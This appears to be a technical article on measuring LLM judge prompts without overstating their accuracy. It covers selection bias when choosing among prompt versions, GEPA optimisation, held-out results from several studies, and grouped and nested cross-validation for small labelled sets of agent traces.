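The best of $k$ versions scores below some level only if all $k$ do. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the chance that one version scores less than $t$ standard errors above its true accuracy, using the normal approximation. For $k$ independent versions, the chance that the best one does so is $\Phi(t)^k$. Taking the average of that distribution gives the expected excess of the winner's score over its true accuracy $p$ on $n$ traces:

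$$\text{excess} = a_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad a_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} t\,k\,\varphi(t)\,\Phi(t)^{k-1}\,dt$$

Here $\varphi$ is the normal density. For 20 versions, $a_k$ is 1.87, so the winner scores about 87% on average even though its true accuracy is 80%.

| Equally good versions | Excess in standard errors | Accuracy, 120 traces | TNR, 24 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.1 points | 4.6 points |
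| 5 | 1.16 | 4.2 points | 9.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.6 points | 12.6 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.8 points | 15.2 points |

The TNR column applies if the shop picks the version with the highest TNR. Its figures are slightly too high because no version can score above 100%. An exact calculation for 20 versions gives 14 points instead of 15. The excess grows slowly as versions are added, and even 100 versions would raise the accuracy figure only to about 9 points.

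The shop's development set has 92 traces, which raises the 20-version figure to 7.8 points, or about 12 points with a design effect of 2.5.

Every setup the shop compares on these traces counts as a version, even if it differs from another only in its threshold, judge model or worked examples. Five prompts, each tried at four thresholds, make 20 versions.

Candidates like these are closely related, which reduces the excess. Two prompts that share most of their wording get most of the same traces right, and luck that lifts every candidate equally can't decide which one wins. If the scores of any two candidates have correlation $\rho$, the expected excess shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The shop can estimate this more directly from $d$, the share of traces that one candidate gets right and the other gets wrong. For equally accurate candidates:

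$$\text{excess} \approx a_k\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

Independent candidates with 80% accuracy would differ on 32% of traces, which gives the same 6.8-point excess as before. If they differ on only 10%, the excess for 20 candidates on 120 traces falls to 3.8 points.

Mitra and Mahmud call the same share "churn". Between the starting prompt and the final one, it ranged from 6% on general-knowledge questions to 35% on the hearsay task, measured on their test items. Those values would put the excess for 20 candidates between 3 and 7 points, so a team can't assume that similar-looking prompts will behave similarly.

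Real candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Suppose the true accuracies of 20 candidates have a standard deviation of 3 points, and their measurement errors on 120 traces are independent with a standard deviation of 3.65 points. The winner then scores about 8.8 points above the average candidate. The genuine share of this lead is the true variance divided by the total variance, 3² / (3² + 3.65²) = 40%, so about 3.6 points are genuine and the other 5.3 are luck.

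Choosing a prompt on the development set is therefore worthwhile, because it usually finds a better judge. But it is a mistake to report the winning prompt's development-set score. The starting prompt wasn't chosen for its score, so if the shop compares the two prompts on that set, all of the winner's luck counts as improvement.

### How GEPA proposes, screens and keeps prompts

A prompt optimiser automates these comparisons. GEPA, which Mabrouk used on the airline judge, works in rounds:

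1. **Propose.** GEPA takes a prompt from its pool and runs it on a small batch of training examples. A second language model reads the full records and the written feedback on them, then rewrites the prompt.
2. **Screen.** GEPA runs the new prompt on the same small batch and discards it unless it beats the prompt it came from.
3. **Keep.** A prompt that passes runs on the whole validation set, which here means the development set. GEPA records its score on each example. Prompts that do best on at least one example can serve as the starting point for later rewrites, unless another prompt makes them redundant.
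4. **Return.** When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

The first two steps use the content and labels of the training traces. The last two steps use only scores from the development traces, but they use these scores repeatedly, once for every prompt that passes the screen.

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, GEPA used batches of three examples and produced six new prompts. Four of the last five appeared 30 runs after the previous prompt, and the other appeared after 36. The 30-run gap is consistent with three runs of the old prompt, three of the new one and 24 for validation. One failed screen would have added the other six runs.

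Screening on three examples takes little compute but is rough. If two equally good judges differ on 10% of traces, the new one will score higher than the old one on three random traces about one time in eight. The chance is higher here because the rewriting model has just read the three examples. Most of the selection therefore happens on the development set.

GEPA's pool creates a second way to overstate the result. One can take the best score that any prompt in the pool achieved on each validation example, then average those scores. This average can be higher than any single prompt's score. For example, if ten judges each toss a coin, then on 99.9% of traces at least one of them will be correct, but you can't tell which one without the label. The score to report is the one that the returned prompt gets by itself on the test set.

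The best single prompt can solve as many items as all the prompts combined. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) used a method based on GEPA to produce seven alternative prompt configurations for a panel of judges. The best configuration got 59.2% of 120 held-out items right. Combining the correct answers of all seven also gave 59.2%, because the others solved no item that the best one missed.

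### What studies found on held-out items

The deep-research study measured the gap most clearly, although it tested an agent rather than a judge. The agent wrote reports with citations and earned a reward between 0 and 1. The researchers compared the first and final prompts on the validation tasks and on test tasks about other topics, and repeated the optimisation with three random seeds.

| Run | Gain on 24 validation tasks | Gain on 500 test tasks | Gap |
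|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| Second | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| Third | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |

All three test gains were clearly above zero, so the tuning worked. But in the first run, a team that had seen only the validation results would have claimed more than twice the true improvement.

Memorisation does not seem to explain the gap, even though almost half of the winning prompt consisted of training questions with their answers. When the researchers ran the prompt on the 24 training questions, the gain was 0.090, about the same as the 0.079 on new topics, so the copied answers apparently did not help. The researchers attribute the gap to choosing between prompts on a few noisy tasks.

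The arithmetic supports the overfitting explanation. Given the spread of the test results, the best of seven equally good prompts would score about 0.06 too high on 24 tasks. In the first run, the winning prompt scored 0.874 on validation and 0.781 on the test, a difference of 0.093. The starting prompt scored 0.030 lower on the validation tasks than on the test tasks, which accounts for the rest of the gap between the validation and test improvements.

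Mitra and Mahmud found a smaller average gap between validation and test gains across more varied tasks. They used GPT-5 to rewrite prompts for two smaller models for up to three rounds, with 14 to 32 validation items in each run. In the 17 runs that returned a changed prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 points on the test. Of the 12 runs that improved on validation, three got worse on the test.

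The average combines tasks with very different results. Ten of the 17 runs each covered one general-knowledge or academic subject, and they gained an average of 2.9 points on validation and 2.6 on the test. The other seven gained an average of 15.0 points on validation and 8.9 on the test. On the hearsay task, which most resembles a judge's work, one model's accuracy rose by 12 points on validation but fell by 2 on the test, and the other's rose by 20 on validation but only 2 on the test.

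Luck in choosing the prompt probably explains only part of the hearsay gap. The best of three equally good prompts would score about 8 points too high on 25 items. From the second round on, the optimiser also read validation items whose results had changed, so it could write rules to fit them. The test gains are uncertain by 7 or 8 points because the test had only 49 items.

A small development set can also fail to distinguish a helpful rewrite from a harmful one. Ji had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, each with a different role, debate whether some evidence supported a claim. On 24 development examples, two rewritten configurations each got 16 right, one more than the original. On 120 held-out items, the original scored 53.3%, while one rewritten configuration scored 59.2% and the other 50.8%.

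The original panel had scored 62.5% on the development examples, so its accuracy also fell by nine points on the held-out items, even though nobody had tuned it. A fall from the development score to the test score therefore doesn't prove overfitting, because the development set may just have been easier. The relevant comparison is between tuning's gain on the development examples and its gain on the held-out items.

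Ji compared eight configurations on the held-out items, so picking the best one reintroduces selection bias. Correcting for seven alternatives raises the p-value for that configuration from 0.016 to about 0.11. On a second set of 120 items, the same rewrite gained 5.0 points, which is stronger support than the first result because the rewrite had already been chosen. Even so, repeated runs of the unchanged panel differed by about 3.3 points.

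The study by Kochelka and colleagues is closest to ordinary judge calibration. Their judge rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully a generated text matched its source data. They revised the prompt repeatedly while running it with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview on 540 texts they had labelled. They then ran the final prompt with several models on those texts and on 108 held-out ones. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

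| Judge model | 540 tuning texts | 108 held-out texts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview (used for tuning) | 0.555 | 0.350 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 |

Kochelka and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's agreement fell because of overfitting. If the held-out texts had been harder, the other models' agreement should have fallen too, but it stayed stable. This doesn't show that tuning is safe, since nobody had revised the prompt in response to those models' mistakes.

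The size of DeepSeek's fall is uncertain. Exact agreement with the human labels fell only from 54.8% to 48.1%, which could easily happen by chance with 108 texts. If the fall is real, choosing the luckiest prompt version is unlikely to be the main cause, because with 540 texts even the best of 20 independent versions would gain only about 4 points of exact agreement by luck. Rules written to fix particular tuning examples are a more likely cause.

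Kochelka and colleagues also looked at the held-out results before picking Kimi K3 as their main judge. The 108 texts therefore partly served as a development set, but Kimi K3's figure is probably only slightly too high because there were so few models to choose from.

Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, found almost no gap, but for a different measure, the agreement between prompts. Three prompts extracted the same information from hospital discharge notes, and an automated loop revised one of them to bring it closer to the other two. The median kappa between prompts was 0.70 on both the 150 notes used for revision and 150 held-out notes.

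There were no human labels, so this measures agreement between prompts, not accuracy. The loop ran for only two rounds and left two of the three prompts unchanged, so a third of the pairwise comparisons couldn't have changed. The result is reassuring about light revision on 150 examples, but it gives the shop little evidence about choosing among 20 judges.

Repeated tuning can also fail to improve a judge's measured agreement, which leaves no gain to overstate. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, tried six versions of a judge that rated 54 directories of code. The first matched the reference rating on 25 directories. After each of four rounds of changes to the rubric and instructions, the judge matched on between 23 and 25. The sixth version, which had to write its reasons before its rating, matched on 28.

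A lead of three directories out of 54 is 5.6 points. If six independent versions were equally good, the best score among them would on average be 8.6 points too high. The average error also fell, so the change may be a real improvement, but the results on these 54 directories don't establish that. People had labelled only 15 of them, and a model tuned to those labels had rated the rest.

### Why prompts may overfit less than expected

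There are good reasons to think that the problem is often small. Some come from generalisation bounds, which guarantee with a stated probability that a prompt's error on new examples is at most its error on the tuning examples plus a penalty. If a team fixes $k$ prompts before seeing the labels, a standard bound with 90% confidence has this penalty:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/0.1)}{2n}}$$

For 20 prompts and 120 traces, the bound is 15 points, about twice the expected excess, because it has to cover unlucky cases as well as average ones.

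An optimiser can write almost any text, so counting all the possible prompts would make $k$ enormous. The way round this is to give every possible prompt a probability $P$ in advance, taken from a language model, and to charge each prompt according to how improbable it is. With $\delta$ as the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, the penalty becomes:

$$\sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(\text{prompt}) + \ln(n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

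The penalty is small for a short, natural instruction, which has a relatively high probability, and much larger for a long list of odd exceptions, which is improbable. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) report in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* that Akinwande and colleagues (2023) used this idea to get bounds within a few points of the true test error on image classification, where they had plenty of data.

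Madras and colleagues calculated error bounds for prompts using 150 to 300 online comments labelled for hate speech. They told the language model what the task was before it assigned probabilities to the prompts, so that suitable prompts received higher probabilities. Their best bound guaranteed an error of at most 46.8%, while the actual test error was 11.2%. They acknowledge that this bound is too loose to be useful in itself, though many bounds for large models exceed 100% and guarantee nothing.

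A judge prompt for agent traces is far too long for these bounds to cover. Suppose it has 600 tokens and the language model gives each one a probability of about 37%, so each adds 1 to $-\ln P$. With the shop's 92 development traces, the penalty is about 180 percentage points. The theory helps explain why short prompts can generalise from few examples, but it does not guarantee that a long rubric will.

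The experiment hints that short prompts are better. When Madras and colleagues optimised for accuracy alone, they got a long question listing protected characteristics and intentions, with an error of 8.7% in tuning and 14.1% on the test. When they optimised for the bound, they got "Is this hate speech?", with 13.1% in tuning and 11.2% on the test. The confidence intervals for the two test errors overlap, so the shorter prompt may not be better, but only the long prompt had a lower error in tuning than on the test.

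Older studies of reused test sets are also reassuring. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for two benchmarks that researchers had used for years. Accuracy on the new ImageNet images was 11 to 14 points lower, but models with higher scores on the old images generally kept their lead. If researchers had spent years selecting models that merely suited the old images, the newest top-scoring models should have lost some of that lead. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined more than a hundred public competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting from repeated submissions.

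The selection formula explains much of the difference between these results and the prompt studies. On the ImageNet benchmark's 50,000 images, the best of 1,000 equally good and independent models with 75% accuracy would score about 0.6 points too high. With 24 examples and the same accuracy, the best of five would score about 10 points too high.

Access to the examples matters as well as their number. The people who entered those competitions saw only scores, not the hidden test items, whereas the hearsay optimiser read some of its validation items. DeepSeek's result suggests that even 540 examples may not prevent overfitting if someone keeps writing rules to fix the judge's mistakes on them. Repeated choice is therefore least dangerous when the development set is large, the candidates are few or very similar, and whoever writes the prompts sees only scores. A team with a few hundred agent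 traces can control the last two conditions, but usually not the first.

### What reduces the problem, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to compare fewer versions. Comparing five independent versions instead of 20 cuts the excess on 120 traces from 6.8 points to 4.2. But it also gives fewer chances to find a good one. In the earlier example, where true accuracy varied by 3 points between versions, the best of 20 was truly 3.6 points better than average, and the best of five would be only 2.2 points better.

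If the test set is sound, the shop can try more candidates, because it will report the test score and not the inflated development score. If there is no separate test set, it should try very few. In both cases, it can use training traces to reject obviously poor candidates before running the rest on the development set.

Running the judge several times on each trace and averaging the results removes some random variation, but it doesn't add traces. In the deep-research study, the average gain on held-out tasks was 0.059 when each run was scored three times and 0.075 when it was scored once. With two optimisation runs per setting, that difference could be chance, but repeated scoring clearly didn't solve the problem.

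Better feedback may help more. In the same experiment, GEPA normally received separate comments on whether each link worked, whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. When the researchers replaced these comments with a single number, the average held-out result fell from a gain of 0.075 to a loss of 0.021. Each figure comes from only two runs, but the result is a reason to give an optimiser the labellers' written reasons for the training traces, which the shop can use at no extra cost once they are written.

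Length limits are meant to stop narrow rules from accumulating in a prompt. Wahi allowed an optimiser at most two edited instructions and one new example per round, and rejected text that copied about ten or more consecutive words from a training case. These checks require almost no extra work, but they can block a useful change, because correcting a contradictory rubric may need several edits at once. Wahi therefore raised the limit when a separate model had identified such a contradiction.

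Wahi suggests telling useful details from overfitted ones by asking whether a rule would still be correct if someone replaced all the labelled cases, and whether the subject itself makes it correct. The shop's 30-day limit meets both conditions because it comes from the refund policy. A rule that marks any refund above $200 as a failure does not, because it was based on three failing traces that happened to exceed that amount.

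*TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) built this kind of control into the optimiser. Before each rewrite, a model discards feedback that applies only to one case or only changes the style. After the rewrite, the method measures how much the prompt has grown and uses a model to judge whether its rules have become narrower. If either has happened, the method adds an instruction to the next rewrite to shorten or generalise the rules. In an object-counting task, for example, "list every item before counting" is a broad rule, while a rule about how to classify tomatoes is narrow.

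Fu and colleagues tuned prompts on puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven. On one five-object puzzle, Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.7% with their method and 69.7% with TextGrad, an optimiser without these controls. On another, tuning with TextGrad lowered Phi-3.5-Mini's score to 46.1%, from 57.0% with a plain instruction to reason step by step. The tests used small models and harder versions of the tasks, so they don't show how much the method would help on new traces of the same kind. The method also needs several extra model calls per round.

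A team can get some of the same benefit by preferring the simpler of two prompts with nearly equal scores. In the deep-research study, the researchers removed all the memorised answers from the winning prompt and kept its general rules. On 100 held-out tasks, the shortened prompt gained 0.047 over the starting prompt, while the full version gained 0.083. The difference was well within the range of chance. A team that always chooses the simpler prompt will sometimes give up a real gain that is too small to confirm with its data.

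### Limiting what each comparison reveals

Two methods from 2015 let people reuse held-out data by limiting the information they get back about it. *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) compares each candidate's score on the training set with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst sees only the training score and so learns almost nothing new about the holdout. If they are far apart, the analyst sees the holdout score with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget.

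In one of their experiments, the labels were random, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. After the analyst had used the holdout to choose variables, an ordinary holdout showed accuracy above 60%, while the reusable holdout's figure stayed near 50%. But each set had 10,000 examples. With the shop's 88 training traces and 92 development traces, the difference between the two scores of a judge with 80% accuracy would have a standard error of 6 points. The threshold would have to be about 12 points to avoid frequent false alarms, and any overfitting smaller than that would go unnoticed.

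Blum and Hardt, in *The Ladder*, designed a similar protection for competition leaderboards. A new entry changes the displayed score only if it beats the previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise the participant sees the old score again and can't tell whether the entry was slightly better or much worse. Their guarantee limits the error to a multiple of:

$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

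For 20 candidates and 92 traces, this is 43 points even before the multiplication, so the formal guarantee is worthless at that size.

The rule is still useful. One version of the Ladder sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the two entries. For pass-or-fail verdicts, that margin, in traces, is roughly the square root of the number of traces that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. If a new prompt corrects the verdicts on seven traces and breaks two, nine have changed and the margin is three. The net gain is five, so the shop accepts the new prompt. If it corrects five and breaks four, the net gain is only one, and the shop keeps the old prompt.

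A script can apply this rule and return only "accepted" or "rejected", which also stops anyone from adjusting a prompt just to get one more trace right. The shop will reject some small improvements under this rule. It will also accept some lucky changes, because a new version that is no better than a fixed old one still beats it by one standard error about one time in six. A stricter paired test would accept fewer lucky changes but reject more real improvements. After several accepted changes, the development score will still be too high.

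## Cross-validation when a separate test set would be too small

With 300 labels, the shop can set aside a test set with 24 fails. If it had labelled only 25 tasks, it would have 100 traces, 20 of them fails. If 60 of those traces went to a prompt optimiser for training and development, the remaining 40 would form a test set with eight fails. A judge that caught six of the eight would have a TNR of 75%, with a 95% interval of 41–93%.

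Cross-validation holds out each part of the data in turn, so every label is used for both tuning and testing. With five parts, known as folds, all 20 fails count towards the TNR, and each tuning run can use 80 traces instead of 60. But the shop has to run its optimiser six times, and the score no longer measures the exact prompt it deploys.

### Grouped five-fold cross-validation, step by step

1. Divide the 25 tasks into five folds of five tasks each. Keep the four runs of each task together and spread the fails as evenly as possible.
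2. Set one fold aside. Take the original starting prompt and run the whole tuning procedure on the other four folds.
3. Freeze the resulting judge, run it on the fold that was set aside, and save its verdicts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other folds, going back to the original starting prompt every time.
5. Put all 100 saved verdicts into one confusion matrix.
6. Run the same procedure on all 100 traces and deploy the judge it returns.

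Each trace now has one verdict, from a judge that never saw that trace or any other run of its task.

The results might look like this:

| Fold held out | Fails caught | Good traces passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 4 | 15 of 16 |
| 2 | 4 of 4 | 14 of 16 |
| 3 | 1 of 4 | 16 of 16 |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 15 of 16 |
| 5 | 4 of 4 | 14 of 16 |
| All | 15 of 20 | 74 of 80 |

TNR is 75% and TPR is 92.5%. The shop should add up the counts before dividing, because averaging the five TNRs would give a fold with two fails as much weight as one with six. The third fold's low TNR doesn't prove that its judge was worse, because if all five judges truly caught 75% of fails, at least one fold would do this badly about 23% of the time.

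### What has to be redone inside each fold

In step 2, the shop has to redo every choice that relies on labels, including the choice of worked examples in the prompt, using only the four training folds. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), a DSPy optimiser added labelled examples to a judge's prompt, and the judge's mean alignment with human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86 on a validation set. A judge like this needs new examples for every fold. It also needs a new threshold, because a threshold picked on all 100 traces already reflects the labels of the held-out ones.

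Cross-validation adds nothing if you finish the prompt using all 100 traces and then run it on each fold, because the counts from the five folds add up to the same confusion matrix as a single run on all 100 traces. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* explains more generally that cross-validation can't measure the effect of a selection step that happens outside it.

The refund policy can stay the same in every fold because nobody derived it from the labels. The judge model can also stay the same if the shop picked it beforehand. But if someone read 20 of the traces while writing the labelling rule or the starting prompt, the shop can use those 20 only for training and can score the other 80.

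### Choosing and scoring in separate loops

Many optimisers, including GEPA, need a development set to choose between prompts. In cross-validation, that set has to come from the 80 traces in the training folds, not the 20 held-out traces. For example, the 80 could be split into 40 for training and 40 for development.

Nested cross-validation also uses cross-validation to choose the judge's settings. Suppose the shop wants to choose between zero, four and eight worked examples for its prompt. For each outer fold, it divides the other 80 traces into four inner folds. For each setting, it tunes a judge on three inner folds and scores it on the fourth, repeating this until each inner fold has been used for scoring. It then picks the setting with the best overall score, tunes a new judge with that setting on all 80 traces, and runs this judge on the outer fold.

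*Neural network analysis of pharyngeal sounds can detect obstructive upper respiratory disease* uses this scheme with five outer and four inner folds. The study diagnosed dogs from recordings of their breathing and had too few dogs for a useful test set. It also balanced the folds by sex, breed, body condition and disease severity.

The simpler alternative is to cross-validate all three settings on the same five folds and report the best score. That score tends to be too high because the best setting wins partly by luck, as the previous section described. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) keeps prompt selection separate from evaluation for this reason.

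Nesting adds almost no computation if the shop has a fixed list of prompts, none of which were written or revised using these traces. The shop runs every prompt once on all 100 traces and saves the verdicts. For each fold, a script finds the prompt that did best on the other 80 traces and looks up its verdicts on the held-out 20. With 20 prompts, this takes 2,000 judge calls and no optimiser runs.

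### How large the bias was in experiments

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned a classifier with only two adjustable settings on 13 standard datasets with 140 to 1,300 training examples each. Tuning once on all the data before running ten-fold cross-validation gave a lower estimated error on every dataset than repeating the tuning inside each fold. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points and exceeded half a point on two datasets.

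Those biases are small, but a prompt can vary in far more than two ways. Cawley and Talbot also tried a version of the classifier with a separate setting for each input. On a heart dataset with 170 training examples and 13 inputs, this version had a better cross-validation score than the simple one but a higher error on new data (22.8% versus 16.7%). In a simulation with 64 training examples, tuning reduced the average error on new data for the first 30 to 40 steps. After that, the error rose even though the cross-validation score kept improving.

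The bias can be much larger when a procedure has more choices to make. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, generated datasets of 20 to 1,000 examples of noise with arbitrary labels, so an unbiased test would average 50% accuracy. Their procedure picked 10 of 50 input features and then tuned a classifier. When they did both on all the data before cross-validation, the measured accuracy was clearly above 50%, even with 1,000 examples. Nested cross-validation and a single separate test set both gave about 50% at every size.

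Vabalas and colleagues illustrated the cause with ten noise examples, repeating the experiment 1,000 times. A model trained on all ten scored 81% on two of them, while a model trained on the other eight scored 50% on the same two. On data with a real pattern, nested cross-validation levelled off at about 77% accuracy with 700 examples, while the biased method often reported 100% with fewer than 60 examples.

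When Vabalas and colleagues tuned the classifier inside each fold but picked the features beforehand, the accuracy estimate was too high at every sample size. Picking the features inside each fold but tuning beforehand caused much less bias. Picking worked examples or rules for a judge's prompt is probably more like picking features than like adjusting a threshold, so the shop should take the most care to repeat those steps inside each fold.

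*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) shows that the best cross-validated score among many methods can be far too high when the dataset is small. Varoquaux ran almost 50 standard analyses on brain scans after changing the labels so that the expected accuracy was 50%. With data from 12 scanning sessions, the cross-validated scores ranged from 44% to 52%. With only four sessions, one analysis scored 71%.

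### What the combined score estimates

The shop tests five judges, each tuned on 80 traces, and deploys a sixth tuned on 100. The 75% TNR therefore measures how well the tuning procedure works on average with 80 traces. It may be slightly too low for the sixth judge, which had more traces, but that judge could also be an unusually good or bad result of the same procedure.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise and a given set of inputs, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the true error of the model fitted to that data. Cross-validating a second dataset with the same inputs and freshly drawn outcomes would therefore estimate the first model's error just as well. In their logistic regression simulations, the estimate tracked the fitted model's true error, but only weakly.

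The distinction matters most when an optimiser is unstable. If four runs in five produce a judge with a TNR of 85% and the fifth produces one with 35%, cross-validation will estimate a TNR of 75% on average, which is wrong for every judge the optimiser produces.

A single test set has the opposite limitation, because it tests one prompt and not the process that produced it. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, a GEPA prompt raised accuracy on held-out maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The researchers note that this shows the tested prompt generalises, but not that another run would do as well. If the shop tests a prompt and then reruns the optimiser on all its labels, the test score applies only to the old prompt.

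The shop can check whether the final judge is unusual without more labels by running all six judges on a few hundred unlabelled production traces and comparing their verdicts. If the five earlier judges agree with one another on about 92% of traces but the final judge agrees with them on only 80%, the cross-validated score probably doesn't describe the final judge. If it agrees with them about as often as they agree with one another, that is reassuring, although all six judges could share a mistake.

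### Why hand-editing breaks the method

Each tuning run has to start with no knowledge of the held-out fold. Someone who edits the prompt by hand for the first run reads the traces in folds 2 to 5. Fold 2 is held out in the second run, but the editor has already read it and may remember that it contains a voucher dispute. Only the score on the first fold is unaffected, and that fold has just four fails.

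Cawley and Talbot warn against a similar practice, in which researchers adjust a model interactively on all the data in a "preliminary study" and cross-validate it afterwards. In principle, the shop could find five people and have each tune the prompt for one fold. For most teams, a single split like the one Kochelka and colleagues used is more realistic.

An optimiser can start each fold with no information from earlier folds, but only if the team resets it. Each run needs a new session and a folder that contains only that fold's training traces, with no saved prompts, notes or cached feedback from earlier runs. A coding assistant that keeps a memory between sessions can carry over what it saw in earlier folds, as a human editor can.

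People can also leak information by changing the optimiser after seeing the results. If the shop sees a TNR of 75%, allows longer prompts and reruns all five folds, it is choosing between two procedures on the same 100 traces. It should either make that choice in an inner cross-validation loop or report how many procedures it tried.

### Optimiser runs and their cost

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* set an optimiser budget of 240 scored calls per GEPA run, and *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), a study of how models answer questions with false assumptions, allowed up to 500. The table applies both budgets to the shop's 100 traces. It includes the final run that produces the deployed judge and the calls that score held-out traces, but not the calls to the model that rewrites the prompt.

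| Method | Optimiser runs | Judge calls, 240 per run | Judge calls, 500 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test set of 40 traces | 1 | 280 | 540 |
| Five folds, with one development set inside each | 6 | 1,540 | 3,100 |
| Ten random 60/40 splits | 11 | 3,040 | 5,900 |
| Nested, with three settings and four inner folds | 78 | 20,320 | 40,600 |

The last row has so many runs because each outer fold needs 3 × 4 = 12 inner runs, plus one with the chosen setting. The five outer folds take 65 runs, and repeating the procedure on all 100 traces takes another 13.

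If a judge call costs five cents, five-fold cross-validation with the smaller budget costs $77. At the earlier estimates of $9 to $38 per labelled trace, the same money would buy two to eight more labels. Full nesting would cost about $1,016, enough for roughly 27 to 113 labels, of which 5 to 22 would be fails. A team that can get more traces may do better to fix the settings in advance and spend the money on labels.

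### Intervals when the folds share training data

The Wilson interval for 15 of 20 fails is 53–89%, but it assumes that the 20 verdicts are independent. Traces in the same fold share a judge, and any two of the five judges share 60 of their 80 training traces. For $n$ traces in $K$ folds, Bates and colleagues give the variance of the average error as:

$$\frac{a_1}{n} + \frac{n/K-1}{n}\,a_2 + \frac{n-n/K}{n}\,a_3$$

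Here $a_1$ is the variance of the error on one trace, $a_2$ is the covariance between two traces in the same fold, and $a_3$ is the covariance between two traces in different folds. The usual formula keeps only the first term. With 100 traces and five folds, the sum is $0.01a_1 + 0.19a_2 + 0.8a_3$. If both covariances are 1% of $a_1$, the variance is about twice what the usual formula gives, so the interval should be about 1.4 times as wide.

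The shop can't calculate the covariances from its own results. Bates and colleagues cite a 2004 proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that a single round of cross-validation can't give an unbiased estimate of this variance. In one difficult simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and they needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. With 100 observations and 20 features, the corrected intervals were 1.2 to 1.5 times as wide.

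Bates and colleagues correct the intervals with a method they also call nested cross-validation, although it estimates uncertainty instead of choosing settings. They used 200 random divisions of the data, which would require more than 10,000 optimiser runs for a judge. An approach that needs less computation is to divide the number of fails by the square of the widening factor and use the result to calculate the Wilson interval.

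| Widening factor | Fails counted as | 95% interval for a TNR of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 20 | 53–89% |
| 1.2 | 13.9 | 49–90% |
| 1.6 | 7.8 | 41–93% |

Widening the interval by a factor of 1.6 makes it as wide as the one from the eight-fail test set, so the extra fails add no precision. Prompt tuning may need more or less widening than these statistical models did, so the shop should report the range. It should also divide the number of fails by the design effect, because several fails may come from the same task.

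The spread of scores between folds is a poor substitute for this calculation. In 1,000 simulations of a classifier with about 75% accuracy, Varoquaux compared its cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new examples. He tested leave-one-out, in which each example is its own fold, and 50 random splits that each held out 20% of the data. The table compares the margin of error he observed with the one calculated from the spread between folds or splits.

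| Examples | Leave-one-out: observed | Leave-one-out: calculated | 50 splits: observed | 50 splits: calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18.9 points | ±13.8 | ±15.3 | ±3.4 |
| 100 | ±10.3 points | ±7.4 | ±8.1 | ±2.0 |
| 300 | ±5.9 points | ±4.1 | ±4.1 | ±1.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.9 points | ±2.2 | ±2.1 | ±0.6 |

Repeated splits were somewhat more accurate than leave-one-out, but the margin of error calculated from them was only about a quarter of the real one. The test sets overlap, so their scores vary less than scores on new data would.

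The same problem affects *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026), which ran GEPA on five random splits with 59 training, 59 validation and usually 1,076 test examples. The baseline prompt's accuracy was 78.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points between splits. If all five splits came from the same 1,194 examples, any two test sets had about 90% of their examples in common. With that much overlap, random splitting alone would give a fixed prompt a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The ordinary standard error for 1,076 independent examples is 1.2 points, three times as large.

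Repeated splits can still show how much an optimiser's results depend on which traces it gets. The shop could run ten splits and check whether any of them produces a much worse judge, though all ten would draw on the same 20 fails.

### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| Someone edits the prompt by hand | One test set |
| The score has to describe the exact judge that the team deploys | One test set |
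| A test set would hold at least 20 traces of the rarer class | One test set |
| Tuning is automatic and a test set would hold fewer than 20 | Grouped cross-validation, with every choice made inside the folds |
| The team also has to choose between optimiser settings | The same, with inner folds if it can afford them |
| The question is how stable the optimiser is | Repeated grouped splits, in addition to one of the methods above |

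The cut-off of 20 is a judgement, and the first two rows take priority over it. A team that edits by hand and has 100 traces should keep the earlier split of 30 for training and 70 for testing. The shop has 300 traces, with 24 fails in its test set, so it doesn't need cross-validation for its final score. It could still use grouped folds within its 180 training and development traces to compare optimiser settings, because the test set stays unopened.

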